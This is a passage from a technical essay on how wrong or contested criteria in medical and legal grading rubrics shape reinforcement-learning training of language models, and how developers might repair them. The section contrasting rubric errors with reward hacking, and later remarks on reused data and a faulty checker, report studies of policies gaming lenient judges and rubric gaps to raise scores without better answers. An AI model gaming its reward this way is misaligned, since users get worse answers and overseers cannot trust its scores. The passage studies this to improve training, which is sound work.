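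Researchers also mean different things by tolerance. Rahman and colleagues found that most models stayed close to their clean-label results with up to 30% of labels wrong. Zhu and Kang measured a 1.5% loss with 10% of labels wrong and concluded that no level of error was safe. The two studies could have found much the same relationship between wrong labels and performance.

These figures don't show how many wrong criteria a medical or legal rubric can safely contain. The studies measured average accuracy on test questions, and a model can do well on average while reliably repeating a mistake it learned from a wrong criterion. If 2% of criteria are wrong, the effect on a HealthBench score might be too small to notice, even if the model learned all of the mistakes.

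### Why a wrong criterion gains influence

A wrong criterion can gain influence during training even if nobody changes it, because advantages depend on differences between rollouts in a group. A criterion that every rollout meets has no effect on the update. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on training a document-reading model, similarly notes that a component of its reward with a small weight can dominate if it varies a lot between rollouts.

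If the policy meets a criterion in a share *p* of its rollouts, the variance of the verdict is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the policy meets the criterion half the time, and it falls to zero when the policy always or never meets it. If the verdicts are independent and criterion *k* is worth *w*ₖ points, the variances add up:

variance of the points = sum over all criteria of *w*ₖ² × *p*ₖ × (1 − *p*ₖ)

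In this example, a rubric has eight sound criteria and one wrong one, each worth one point. The policy meets the wrong criterion half the time, so that criterion contributes 0.25 to the variance of the score. The table shows what happens as the policy gets better at meeting the sound criteria. The last column is the average difference in advantage between rollouts that meet the wrong criterion and rollouts that don't, in a large group.

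| Sound criteria met | Variance from the eight sound criteria | Wrong criterion's share of the variance | Advantage gained by meeting the wrong criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.68 | 13% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 26% | 1.02 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 40% | 1.26 |
| 98% | 0.16 | 61% | 1.57 |

In small groups, the wrong criterion often determines the advantages by itself. When the policy meets each of the eight sound criteria 98% of the time, all four rollouts in a group meet all eight in about 52% of groups. In most of those groups, the rollouts still differ on the wrong criterion, so it alone determines the advantages in about 46% of all groups.

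Policies do reach such high scores on their training rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, and late in training a lenient judge gave it an average reward of 98.0%. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when all rollouts in a group earned the same score, the reason was almost always that they all met the criteria.

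The calculation is a simplification. Verdicts are often correlated, for example because long answers meet more criteria. The policy also won't keep meeting the wrong criterion half the time, because each update makes the mistake more likely. Once the policy has learned to make the mistake in nearly every rollout, the criterion's variance falls towards zero, so low variance late in training is no evidence that a criterion was harmless.

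Some training methods give more weight to criteria that still separate the rollouts. A comparison method in *RuACT* (2026) multiplies each weight by 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of rollouts that meet the criterion. In the last row of the table, this would raise the wrong criterion's share of the variance from 61% to 77%. *CompoWorld* (2026) weights each criterion by 1 − *p*, which would raise the wrong criterion's share of the variance above 99%. This weighting improved *CompoWorld*'s evaluation score from about 0.70 to 0.75, so it can work well with good criteria. But it gives more weight to any criterion that rollouts often fail, whether the requirement is difficult to meet or should be ignored.

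A statistical model of the verdicts might help to find a wrong criterion by showing that its verdicts conflict with those on the other criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, estimate an answer's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts instead of adding up points. But the method assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, and a wrong one may not.

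### How this differs from reward hacking

In reward hacking, a policy raises its score without giving better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found two forms of it in rubric training. In the first, the policy exploits the judge. They trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The share of these that three frontier models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the judge credited a two-part criterion when the answer satisfied only one part. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

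In the second form, the policy exploits what the rubric leaves out. Even after the policy was trained with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding something.

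When a criterion wrongly rewards telling a user in Osaka to call 911, a policy that gives this advice is following the rubric, not exploiting a gap in it or a careless judge. Comparing a weak judge with a strong one therefore won't reveal the problem. A judge that grades without the rubric may catch the mistake, but only if it can identify the right answer. Developers need specialists or a reliable source to catch false claims that models commonly repeat.

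### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on what is wrong with the criterion. Suppose four rollouts for the user in Osaka all recommend the injection and none recommends having the friend walk. Two name 119, one names 911 and one gives no number. The table shows each rollout's advantage after different repairs to the criterion that gives 5 points for 911.

| Treatment of the criterion | Each answer naming 119 | Answer naming 911 | Answer with no number |
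|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Correct it to require 119 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Delete it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the sign, so that 911 costs 5 points | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Halve it to 2.5 points | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Drop it at random from half the updates | −0.58 or 0 | +1.73 or 0 | −0.58 or 0 |

Of these repairs, only correcting the criterion teaches the policy to give the right number. Correction requires someone who knows what the criterion should say, and the new text needs its own review. The corrected criterion should be no narrower than the medicine or law requires. For example, the amlodipine criterion should credit any suitable first-choice drug.

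Deleting a wrong criterion stops the harm but leaves its subject ungraded. That is fine for duplicates, such as the negative criteria in the leg-cramp rubric. It works poorly for a criterion about an emergency number, because training would no longer reward the policy for giving one. Deletion can still be a sensible temporary measure while a specialist writes a replacement.

Reversing a criterion's sign is right when the sign was the mistake, as in the criterion about following the dispatcher's instructions. In other cases, it can create a new error. In the table, the reversed criterion rewards the answer with no number as much as the answers with the right number. Reversing the amlodipine criterion would penalize a good drug.

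Lowering the weight is appropriate when a criterion is sound but carries too many points, but it does not fix a false criterion. In the table, halving the points changes nothing, because no other criterion separates the rollouts and the advantage formula divides out the size of the gap. In the earlier example with nine criteria, halving the wrong criterion's weight would at first cut its share of the variance from 13% to 4%, but that share would rise to 28% by the time the policy met 98% of the sound criteria.

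Randomly dropping criteria slows the harm from a wrong criterion but doesn't change its direction. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that, before the advantages are standardized, dropping every criterion with the same probability reduces each one's average effect by the same proportion. A wrong criterion therefore keeps its share of the influence on average, though its share can rise in a single update. For example, if the policy meets each of eight sound criteria 70% of the time and only four of them remain alongside the wrong one, the wrong criterion's share of the variance rises from 13% to 23%.

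### Which repairs have experiments tested?

The best evidence for correcting wrong criteria comes from work on database queries. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with database queries written by people, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed for noisy rewards did not reliably close the gap.

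Those were real human errors, so the experiment resembles training on a wrong expert criterion more closely than an experiment with random flips does. But its error rate was far higher than any the audits found in HealthBench, and a single reference query determined the reward for each question. Correcting a few criteria in a medical rubric would therefore probably have a smaller effect on average scores.

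*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revised medical criteria between stages of training to stop judges from crediting content that wasn't in the answer. In one test, everything that satisfied a criterion was deleted from answers that had earned credit for it, and GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time. A clearer criterion can reduce such errors. For instance, "considers the patient's location" lets an answer earn points for noting that guidelines vary by region, while "asks for the patient's location" does not.

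Fan and Yoon accept a revised criterion only if it brings the judge closer to reference judgements on cases held back for testing and preserves the original meaning. The second condition stops the rubric from drifting towards what the policy already does. It would also preserve a false medical requirement, perhaps in clearer words. Their full method raised scores on HealthBench Hard by 2.46 to 3.19 points, but it also changed the weights and the way the judge awarded credit, so the revisions alone may not explain the gain.

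Yang, Guo and colleagues tested whether randomly dropping criteria during training protects against lenient judges. They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to HealthBench Hard every 20 steps. Without dropping, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. Dropping about half the criteria at each step raised that average to 30.1%. On science questions, the average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best overall.

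They also tried dropping similar criteria together, because when only one is dropped, its duplicate can keep rewarding the same behaviour. If two duplicate criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped independently, both disappear only 25% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes both 50% of the time. Block dropping improved the stronger judge's scores further. A method that gave more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differed did worse than no intervention, averaging 27.0% on HealthBench Hard.

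These results are about judges that give too much credit. The stronger judge graded answers against rubrics, so the experiment was not designed to detect false content in the criteria. A developer may have good reason to use random dropping, but should not expect it to repair a wrong criterion.

Egashira and colleagues also tested alternating between the faulty checker and a perfect one as a remedy. Using the perfect checker every tenth step largely prevented plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, in most cases the model kept using the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A model can satisfy both checkers when the faulty one rewards "Certainly", but not when it rewards the wrong emergency number.

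None of these studies trained one model on rubrics with known mistakes by doctors or lawyers and another on the corrected rubrics. This experiment would be fairly simple with JHealthBench-L, because Hisada and colleagues already have both versions of many criteria. It would need more tasks than their 79 consultations, and it should check the specific advice that changed as well as compare overall scores.

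### Rescoring and retraining

Correcting a criterion changes future rewards but does not undo updates already made to the model. The developer needs to rescore old rollouts only if it will use them again, for example to train another model, choose the best checkpoint or compare scores before and after the correction.

Stored rollouts can spread a fault to other models trained on them. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on data where only 1.2% of the examples contained reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the models began hacking within 100 steps. A developer who reuses answers from a policy trained on a wrong criterion should therefore rescore and filter them first.

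If the repair changed only the points or the sign, or deleted the criterion, the developer can recalculate the scores from stored verdicts. If the wording changed, the judge has to reread the answers. All rollouts in a group must be scored with the same version of the rubric. Otherwise, an answer naming 119 scored under the old version and an answer naming 911 scored under the new one would both earn 10 of 15 points.

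To decide whether to repeat the training, the developer can sample the policy's current answers to the affected task and similar ones, and compare them with answers from a checkpoint saved before the training used the criterion. If the policy still gives the correct advice fairly often, continued training with the corrected criterion may be enough. If 20% of rollouts give the correct advice, a group of 16 contains at least one correct example 97% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 1%, only 15% of groups do.

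The extreme case appears in Rad and colleagues' theory, where this kind of training cannot bring back an answer that the policy never produces. The developer then needs to return to an earlier checkpoint or first fine-tune the policy on correct examples. The earlier checkpoint is safer if the criterion appeared in many tasks, since sampling may not reveal everything the policy learned from it.

Good records make these decisions much easier. For each change, the developer should record the old and new text and points, the date, the reason and the source. The log for each rollout should include the rubric version and the verdict on every criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a partial example of this practice. Its data release includes the original rubrics and the number that the researchers kept, repaired or excluded. But its automatic checks cover only structure, such as whether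 every criterion appears exactly once, so a "repaired" rubric can still contain a false statement.

A confirmed mistake is also a reason to search the other rubrics for the same claim. If one criterion requires advice to call 911 outside North America, others may too, and the policy would still learn the mistake from them if only the first were corrected.

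## What does a contested criterion do in training, and how should it be handled?

A developer who finds a wrong criterion can usually ask a specialist to correct it. If the criterion is contested, such as one that awards 6 points for advising a healthy 80-year-old to start a statin, a cardiologist and a geriatrician may each propose a revision that the other rejects.

The training algorithm doesn't adjust for disagreement among specialists. Each update makes equally good answers that advise against statins less likely, until the policy recommends the drug to nearly every such patient. The policy also isn't rewarded for mentioning that specialists disagree.

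*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a related problem. "Ambiguity collapse" occurs when a term such as "hate speech" or "qualified" has several legitimate meanings and a model uses only one of them, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what the term should mean. The statin dispute is about what to do rather than what a word means, but the effect on the user is similar, because a patient who gets one confident recommendation can't tell that another specialist would have advised the opposite.

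Doctors also give patients one side of a dispute, and English negligence law often allows this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more when a model does it. A model applies its choice to a huge number of people, users often take its answer as final, and, unlike a clinical guideline, the answer has no identifiable author or appeal procedure. The choice can also spread if developers use the model's answers as references for new rubrics. Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate these risks with examples but don't measure them, and they accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful.

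### Judges fill gaps with the majority view

A developer might try to stay neutral by leaving the disputed point out of the rubric and trusting the judge. The Thai bar study mentioned earlier, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), shows what can happen. Three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers, using the same official answers and grading regulation.

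The examiners disagreed on how to score three answers to a question about company directors. The candidates had reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, leaving out the exception for people who deal with the company in good faith. The official answer treats that exception as decisive. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but the regulation does not specify which range applies when the decisive citation is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two gave them between 6 and 8.

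Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average of at least 5, which is in or near the majority's range. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. No model reproduced the strict examiner's reading, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close, with an average of 2.33 from inconsistent scores of 0.5, 1 and 5.5. The three models that the researchers studied most closely named the missing provision in every explanation they gave for these answers, so they had detected the omission.

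Over all 15 answers, those three models agreed with each other much more than the examiners did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.36). Without the three disputed answers, the gap nearly disappears (0.79 against 0.73). The models therefore agreed more partly because they all missed one side of the dispute. A developer who picks the judge that best matches the average examiner would favour judges like these, because a judge that applied the strict reading would match the average less well. Nagl recommends validating judges against a set of acceptable grades when more than one grade is defensible, and cites a study in which judges chosen to match a single label performed up to 31% worse.

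The evidence is thin, since it comes from three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner. The majority was also more lenient than the dissenter, so the models may tend towards leniency rather than towards the majority view. Either tendency would matter in training. The same regulation gives 2 to 4 points to a wrong conclusion with good reasoning. If two rollouts reach the right conclusion without the key citation, and two others reach a wrong one with good reasoning and earn 3 points each, training would make the right conclusion more likely if the judge gave it 7 points, but the wrong one more likely if the judge gave the right one only 1 point.

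### Why rewarding expert support does not preserve a split

Setting each answer's reward to the share of specialists who support it does not teach a policy to give the answers in those proportions. If 60% of specialists would recommend the statin and 40% would not, an answer recommending it could earn 0.6 and an answer against it 0.4, but a policy trained on these rewards does not learn to recommend the statin 60% of the time.

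Let *p* be the probability that the policy recommends the drug. Its expected reward is

0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*

This rises with *p* all the way to 1, so the policy with the highest reward always gives the majority's answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a 51% majority and calls the extreme result "preference collapse". The reward model in that example represents people's preferences perfectly, but the minority's preference still disappears because the algorithm maximizes an average.

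Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, known as a KL penalty. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer half the time and the penalty has a strength of 0.1. Training then maximizes

0.4 + 0.2*p* − 0.1 × [*p* ln(*p* ÷ 0.5) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) ÷ 0.5)]

The slope of this expression is 0.2 − 0.1 × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which falls as *p* rises, so the expression is largest where the slope is zero. There the log odds are 2, so the odds are *e*², or about 7.4 to 1, and *p* is about 0.88. The policy recommends the statin about 88% of the time, although only 60% of specialists would.

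The general rule follows from a result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives for any set of answers:

final odds = starting odds × *e*^(difference in reward ÷ penalty strength)

A stronger penalty can turn an even start into a 60/40 split, but only by coincidence. A 60/40 split requires a strength of 0.49 and a 90/10 split requires 0.36, so no single setting works for every criterion. If the policy already gives the answers in the right proportion, any difference in reward pushes it away from it.

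GRPO exaggerates the majority further, because its advantage formula divides out the size of the gap. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where training settles when there are two possible answers. With the same penalty strength and both answers equally likely at the start, their formulas give the majority's answer a probability of about 95% with two rollouts per task, and 99.8% with a very large number of rollouts. These probabilities are the same whether the majority is 51% or 90%.

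Choosing one specialist at random to score each pair of rollouts reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If specialists split 60/40, Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two predicts that the model will give the majority's answer 81% of the time.

Other training objectives can preserve a split. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. If the rewards for two answers are the logarithms of 0.6 and 0.4, the best policy under their method gives those answers exactly 60% and 40% of the time. Applied directly, the method made one small model's text barely readable, so they had to restrict the bonus to natural-looking responses. The restricted version brought two models 29% and 41% closer to the target preferences than standard training did. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the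 probability of the outcome. If the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 and the policy gives the answers 60% and 40% of the time, both rewards become 1, so training doesn't shift the policy.

These methods suit tasks such as imitating the range of answers in an opinion survey, but preserving a split is a poor goal for medical advice. If specialists were split 60–40 in favour of a drug, 60 of 100 identical patients would be told to start it and 40 would be told not to, and none would learn that specialists disagree. The share of specialists who favour a treatment also doesn't show whether it suits a particular patient.

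### What different criteria reward

A better approach is to change what the criterion rewards. Suppose four rollouts for the 80-year-old earn the same points on every other criterion. One recommends the statin, and another advises against it for equally sound reasons. A third explains both positions accurately and helps the patient choose. The fourth just says that experts disagree and suggests asking a doctor. The table shows their advantages under different uses of the 6 points.

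| Use of the 6 points | Recommends the statin | Advises against it | Explains both positions | Only says experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward recommending the statin | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward by expert support (3.6 and 2.4 points) | +1.35 | +0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Delete the criterion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward following the patient's stated wish to avoid more pills | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
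| Accept either recommendation | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward sound reasons for any position | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Reward an accurate account of both sides (half the points for one side) | 0 | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| Reward any mention of disagreement | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

### Deleting the criterion or making it conditional

Deleting a contested criterion stops the rubric from favoring either answer, but it doesn't make the policy balanced. If both answers earn the same reward, their odds stay where they started. A policy that recommended statins 95% of the time before training will tend to go on doing so, and it can be as overconfident as before. The preference can also return through other parts of the reward, since a judge that gives a single overall mark may apply its own preference, as the Thai results suggest. Deletion is still reasonable for a minor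 point.

A conditional criterion is better when the disagreement depends on something the task can specify. In 2019, for example, a criterion about misusing a company database could have required one answer for a user in Miami and another for a user in San Francisco. For the statin, the right answer might depend on what the patient wants. One 80-year-old will accept an extra daily pill for a small chance of avoiding a stroke, while another already takes nine and wants no more. If the task doesn't include the patient's wishes, the criterion can reward a response that asks about them or gives advice for each case.

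The training tasks have to include both kinds of patient. If nine in ten want every possible treatment, the policy can score well by recommending the drug to everyone. A developer can reduce this risk by writing each task in two versions that differ only in the patient's wishes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that adding conditions to criteria would help. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians grading HealthBench answers split about twice as often when the conversation lacked context, so some apparent disputes may arise because physicians imagine different patients. But more detail doesn't resolve every dispute. In 2019, no fact about a user in Philadelphia could settle which reading of the computer crime law applied there. A condition can also hide a dispute. "Recommends a statin if the patient is suitable" leaves the judge to decide who is suitable, which is what the specialists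 disagree about.

### Accepting either position or crediting reasons

A criterion can accept either recommendation, so an answer loses no points for choosing one over the other. This works well for a choice between two acceptable drugs. In a real dispute, though, an answer that explains both positions earns no points unless the criterion accepts that too.

Even if two answers earn equal rewards, the model may stop giving one of them during training. In theory, the KL penalty keeps their relative probabilities where they started. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which very simple language models earned the same reward for every valid output. With a weak penalty, nearly all the outputs became valid but they also became much less varied, for all eight starting models. Large language models may behave differently, but a developer whose rubric accepts either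 answer should still check whether the model has settled on one.

Somebody also has to list the acceptable positions, which could come from answers by specialists who take different sides. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tried a similar approach with a model as the teacher. Their method compares four teacher answers with the student's own rollouts, to avoid turning one answer's choices into requirements. In their tests, using several teacher answers improved the rubrics more than any other part of the design did. Most of the gains were in mathematics, where different methods lead to the same result. Four answers from one model could easily all take the same side on statins, so a developer working on medical questions would need to deliberately choose specialists who disagree.

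Crediting reasons goes further, because it requires an answer to argue for its conclusion. The 6 points could become 2 for explaining that trials have included few healthy people of this age, 2 for relating the expected benefit to this patient's risks and other medicines, and 2 for a conclusion that follows from those considerations. An answer for or against the drug can earn all 6. Nagl argues for this kind of criterion in law, because a rubric that credits bare results penalizes defensible alternatives and rewards guessing. Crediting reasons also fits the answer latitude that German courts give exam candidates.

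The main risk is that AI judges are poor at assessing arguments. Nagl describes one that graded German case solutions against a reference solution and disagreed with human graders most over presentation and over results that candidates had reached by a different line of reasoning. In a Polish study he also reviews, an exam committee failed three model-written judgments for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An AI judge given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. A model trained on such scores could learn to write arguments that only look sound.

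Developers can limit this by keeping separate criteria for errors that both sides would condemn. An answer that recommends a statin despite a serious interaction with the patient's other medicines should lose points, however well it discusses the trials. Narrow criteria also help, because a judge can more easily check whether an answer mentions the trial participants' ages than whether it "reasons well". Even then, specialists can disagree about which reasons are necessary. All three Thai examiners accepted the candidates' conclusions and disagreed only about how much a missing citation damaged the reasoning.

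### Rewarding an account of the dispute

When specialists still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, the most accurate answer often explains the disagreement. A criterion can give points for stating both positions, the main reason for each, and what might lead the patient to choose one. For someone with mild ME/CFS who asks about graded exercise, a good answer would explain why NICE, IQWiG and the therapy's defenders reach different conclusions.

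If this kind of criterion is loosely worded, it rewards hedging. The one in the last row of the table, "mentions that experts disagree", gives an empty answer the same credit as a careful one. The habit may also spread to questions that aren't disputed. Suppose 10% of tasks give 3 points for mentioning a disagreement, and the other 90%, which are settled, neither reward nor penalize it. A policy that can't yet tell these tasks apart gains an average of 0.3 points per task by adding the phrase everywhere. A penalty of more than a third of a point on the settled tasks would make this a net loss. The training set should therefore include settled questions with criteria that penalize invented controversy, such as telling a parent that experts are divided over antibiotics for a cold.

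False balance is harder to prevent, because an answer can describe two real positions and still misstate how strong each one is. An account of the ME/CFS dispute would be misleading if it implied that some experts want housebound patients to join a gym. Counting supporters won't reliably correct this, since a minority may be right, as it was about stomach ulcers. The criterion should state what each position covers and the evidence for it, and a specialist from each side should approve the description of their own view.

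A patient may also need a recommendation. When an 80-year-old has heard both sides and asks what the model would suggest, the criterion can accept either suggestion if the answer says that the suggestion is a judgement and explains what it depends on.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes OP-GRPO, a method for training models to present several views automatically. Each question has a list of reference perspectives, which a small language model matches one to one with the perspectives in an answer. The answer earns up to 1.5 points for the share of references it covers, 0.3 for not repeating itself and 0.2 for its format.

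Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average coverage score to 47.2, compared with 27.3 when the researchers just asked it for several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked in the same way, but it scored slightly higher than the trained model on a separate benchmark (0.441 against 0.428). Without the reward for avoiding repetition, a smaller model's answers kept getting longer, apparently because more text gave it more chances to match a reference.

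The list of perspectives is the weak point in applying Fu and colleagues' method to contested medical criteria. They used everyday moral and social situations, with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They then used a language model to add perspectives until every situation had at least five, but a medical question may have only one or two defensible answers. The reward also doesn't penalize views that match no reference. If the list contains two positions on statins, an answer that explains both gets full marks for coverage, even if it adds a third position that no specialist holds. A medical version would need a list of positions that specialists had examined, and a penalty for anything false or invented.

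### Masking answers that divide the judges

Another approach is to skip training on answers whose scores are in doubt. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RaRE. Two judges read the same rubric and rate each answer from 1 to 5. If their ratings differ by more than a set threshold, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the mean reward of the remaining answers in the group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. For the other answers, RaRE gives more weight to the judge that is more certain of its rating.

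A 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics with a single judge scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, depending on the judge. With RaRE, which uses a pair of judges and a mask, it scored 0.364. The same pair without the mask produced only 0.330. In tests with another pair, the best threshold was 30% of the rating scale, or 1.2 points, which masked about 5% of rollouts. A threshold of 15% lowered the score below that of the untrained model, and one of 35% also did worse than no mask. On science questions, RaRE's gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

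This is fairly good evidence that masking helps with unreliable verdicts, at least for one small model. Masking is a much weaker remedy for contested criteria, because it responds to disagreement between judges, not between specialists. If a criterion requires recommending the statin, two careful judges will both withhold the 6 points from an answer that advises against it, and the mask will do nothing. The Thai study suggests that most judges may take the same side where the rubric leaves the matter open. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove biases that the judges share, and they warn that it may discard cases in which one judge spots a danger that the other misses.

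Even a real disagreement between judges over one criterion can be too small to trigger the mask. If the statin criterion is worth 6 of 20 points and the judges agree on everything else, their scores differ by exactly 30% of the scale, which doesn't exceed the threshold.

A developer could create the missing disagreement by giving one judge the cardiologist's rubric and the other the geriatrician's. But if their scores differed enough to trigger the mask, the mask would remove every answer that takes a side, and the policy would learn only from answers that avoid the question. It would be better to remove the disputed criterion from both rubrics and keep the rollouts, because the policy can still learn from them on the other criteria.

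### When a defensible answer removes later steps

Some contested questions determine which other criteria apply. In an example from Nagl, a legal exam gives four points for question A and six for step B, which arises only if the answer to A is yes. A might be whether the parties made a contract, and B how much the client can claim for its breach. If both answers to A are defensible, a candidate who argues well that there was no contract has no reason to attempt the six-point damages calculation.

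With a denominator of ten, a perfect answer on this path scores 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. An answer that finds a contract but earns only one of the six points for damages scores 0.50. Training would teach the policy to find contracts, even though the rubric accepts either view on A.

With a denominator of four, a perfect "no contract" answer scores 1.00, though it requires less work. Suppose the policy typically earns 90% of the points on A and 60% on B. An answer that finds a contract then earns 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2 of 10 points, or 0.72, while a "no contract" answer earns 3.6 of 4, or 0.90. The policy would learn to answer "no contract" because that lets it skip B, the harder part.

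No fixed denominator in between solves the problem, because the one that makes the two paths equally rewarding changes as the policy learns. At these success rates it is five, since 3.6 ÷ 5 is also 0.72. Once the policy earns 90% on step B too, finding a contract is worth 0.90, and the denominator would have to be four.

The simplest solution is to change the task. German examiners sometimes ask for a *Hilfsgutachten*, an auxiliary opinion on the questions that would arise if the candidate's first conclusion were wrong. A rubric writer can likewise ask the model to estimate the damages in case a court finds a contract after all. Every answer can then earn ten points, and the client gets useful advice. The answers do become longer.

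Where that would be artificial, the "no contract" path needs six points of its own. They might reward answering the best argument for a contract and checking whether the client has another claim, such as the return of money already paid. Nagl says that such paths should be weighted so that equal performance, not equal length, earns equal marks, and lets the examiner choose the rule for the total. A developer could instead compute advantages separately for each path, so that answers denying a contract are compared only with each other. The denominator would then not matter, because it cancels out in the advantage formula. But the policy would learn nothing from a path with a single rollout, and the judge would have to sort the answers into paths correctly.

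The judge also has to distinguish a defensible "no" from a mistaken one. If the facts clearly show a contract, the answer should lose points on A. The rubric's author should decide in advance how much more it loses for never reaching the damages, since German law forbids counting the same error twice. If the answer calculates damages anyway, a new mistake there counts separately. An answer that denies the contract and then awards damages for its breach contradicts itself, and the judge must not score it on whichever path earns more. The judge therefore needs a "not applicable" verdict as well as "met" and "not met", and the log should record why a step was missing.

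Medical rubrics can have the same structure. The statin rubric might also give 2 points for suggesting a moderate dose and 2 for arranging a follow-up blood test. If a reviewer changes only the main criterion to accept either recommendation, an answer against the drug still falls 4 points short. The dose and blood test criteria should apply only when the answer recommends the statin. The rubric should reward comparable work in an answer against it, such as explaining what else would lower the patient's risk and what change in their health would be a reason to reconsider.

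## What should be done when it is unclear which kind a criterion is?

Wrong and contested criteria need different remedies, and a developer may have to choose one before specialists agree which kind a criterion is. Leaving the criterion unchanged while training continues is also a choice, because the criterion still affects the model.

If a developer treats a wrong criterion as contested, the error stays in the reward and appears to be a legitimate position. Suppose a reviewer thinks the 911 criterion for the user in Osaka is one side of a dispute and rewrites it to accept either 911 or 119. Answers with the wrong number then score as high as answers with the right one, so training doesn't discourage the wrong number. Rewarding answers that present "both positions" would be worse, because it would teach the policy to invent a controversy about Japan's emergency number.

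Treating a contested criterion as wrong trains the model to take the reviewer's side. If a geriatrician calls the statin criterion a mistake and reverses its sign, training pushes the model away from statins as strongly as it used to push it towards them. If the developer then searches the other rubrics for the same "mistake", the geriatrician's view spreads to those too.

### When to keep, suspend or correct

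A developer can keep the criterion, correct it as the reviewer proposes, or suspend it (give it no points) while specialists examine it. The table gives a hypothetical loss for each outcome.

| Action | Criterion is sound | Criterion is contested | Criterion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Suspend | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Suspension always costs 2 because the subject goes ungraded. "Correcting" a sound criterion costs 10 because the replacement would be wrong. If *s*, *c* and *w* are the probabilities that the criterion is sound, contested and wrong, the expected losses are:

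keep = 4*c* + 10*w*

suspend = 2

correct = 10*s* + 5*c*

If the criterion must be either sound or wrong, the developer should keep it when the chance that it is wrong is below 20%, suspend it between 20% and 80%, and correct it above 80%. In the earlier calculation, that chance was 49% after a strong model's failure, so the developer should suspend the criterion. After a weaker model's failure it was only 15%, so the developer should keep it.

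The thresholds change once specialists agree that the criterion is either wrong or contested. Keeping it then results in a loss of at least 4, so it is never the best choice. The developer should correct the criterion if it is more than 60% likely to be wrong, and otherwise suspend it.

Nobody has measured these losses in a real training run, and they vary between criteria. Suspending a rubric's only criterion about calling an ambulance might cause a loss of 5 instead of 2. If that criterion is either sound or wrong, suspending it then has no advantage at any probability, and the developer should switch directly from keeping it to correcting it when the probability that it is wrong reaches 50%.

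### The sertraline rubric

A woman with postpartum depression is breastfeeding and takes 50 mg of sertraline, an antidepressant. She asks whether there is a good time to take her dose so that she feels less groggy, and what else might help. HealthBench's rubric has 21 criteria for the reply, and Hisada and colleagues single out five that clash:

- +7 for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up
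- −10 for recommending such changes without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first
- −8 for suggesting that changes to the schedule always require seeing a healthcare provider first
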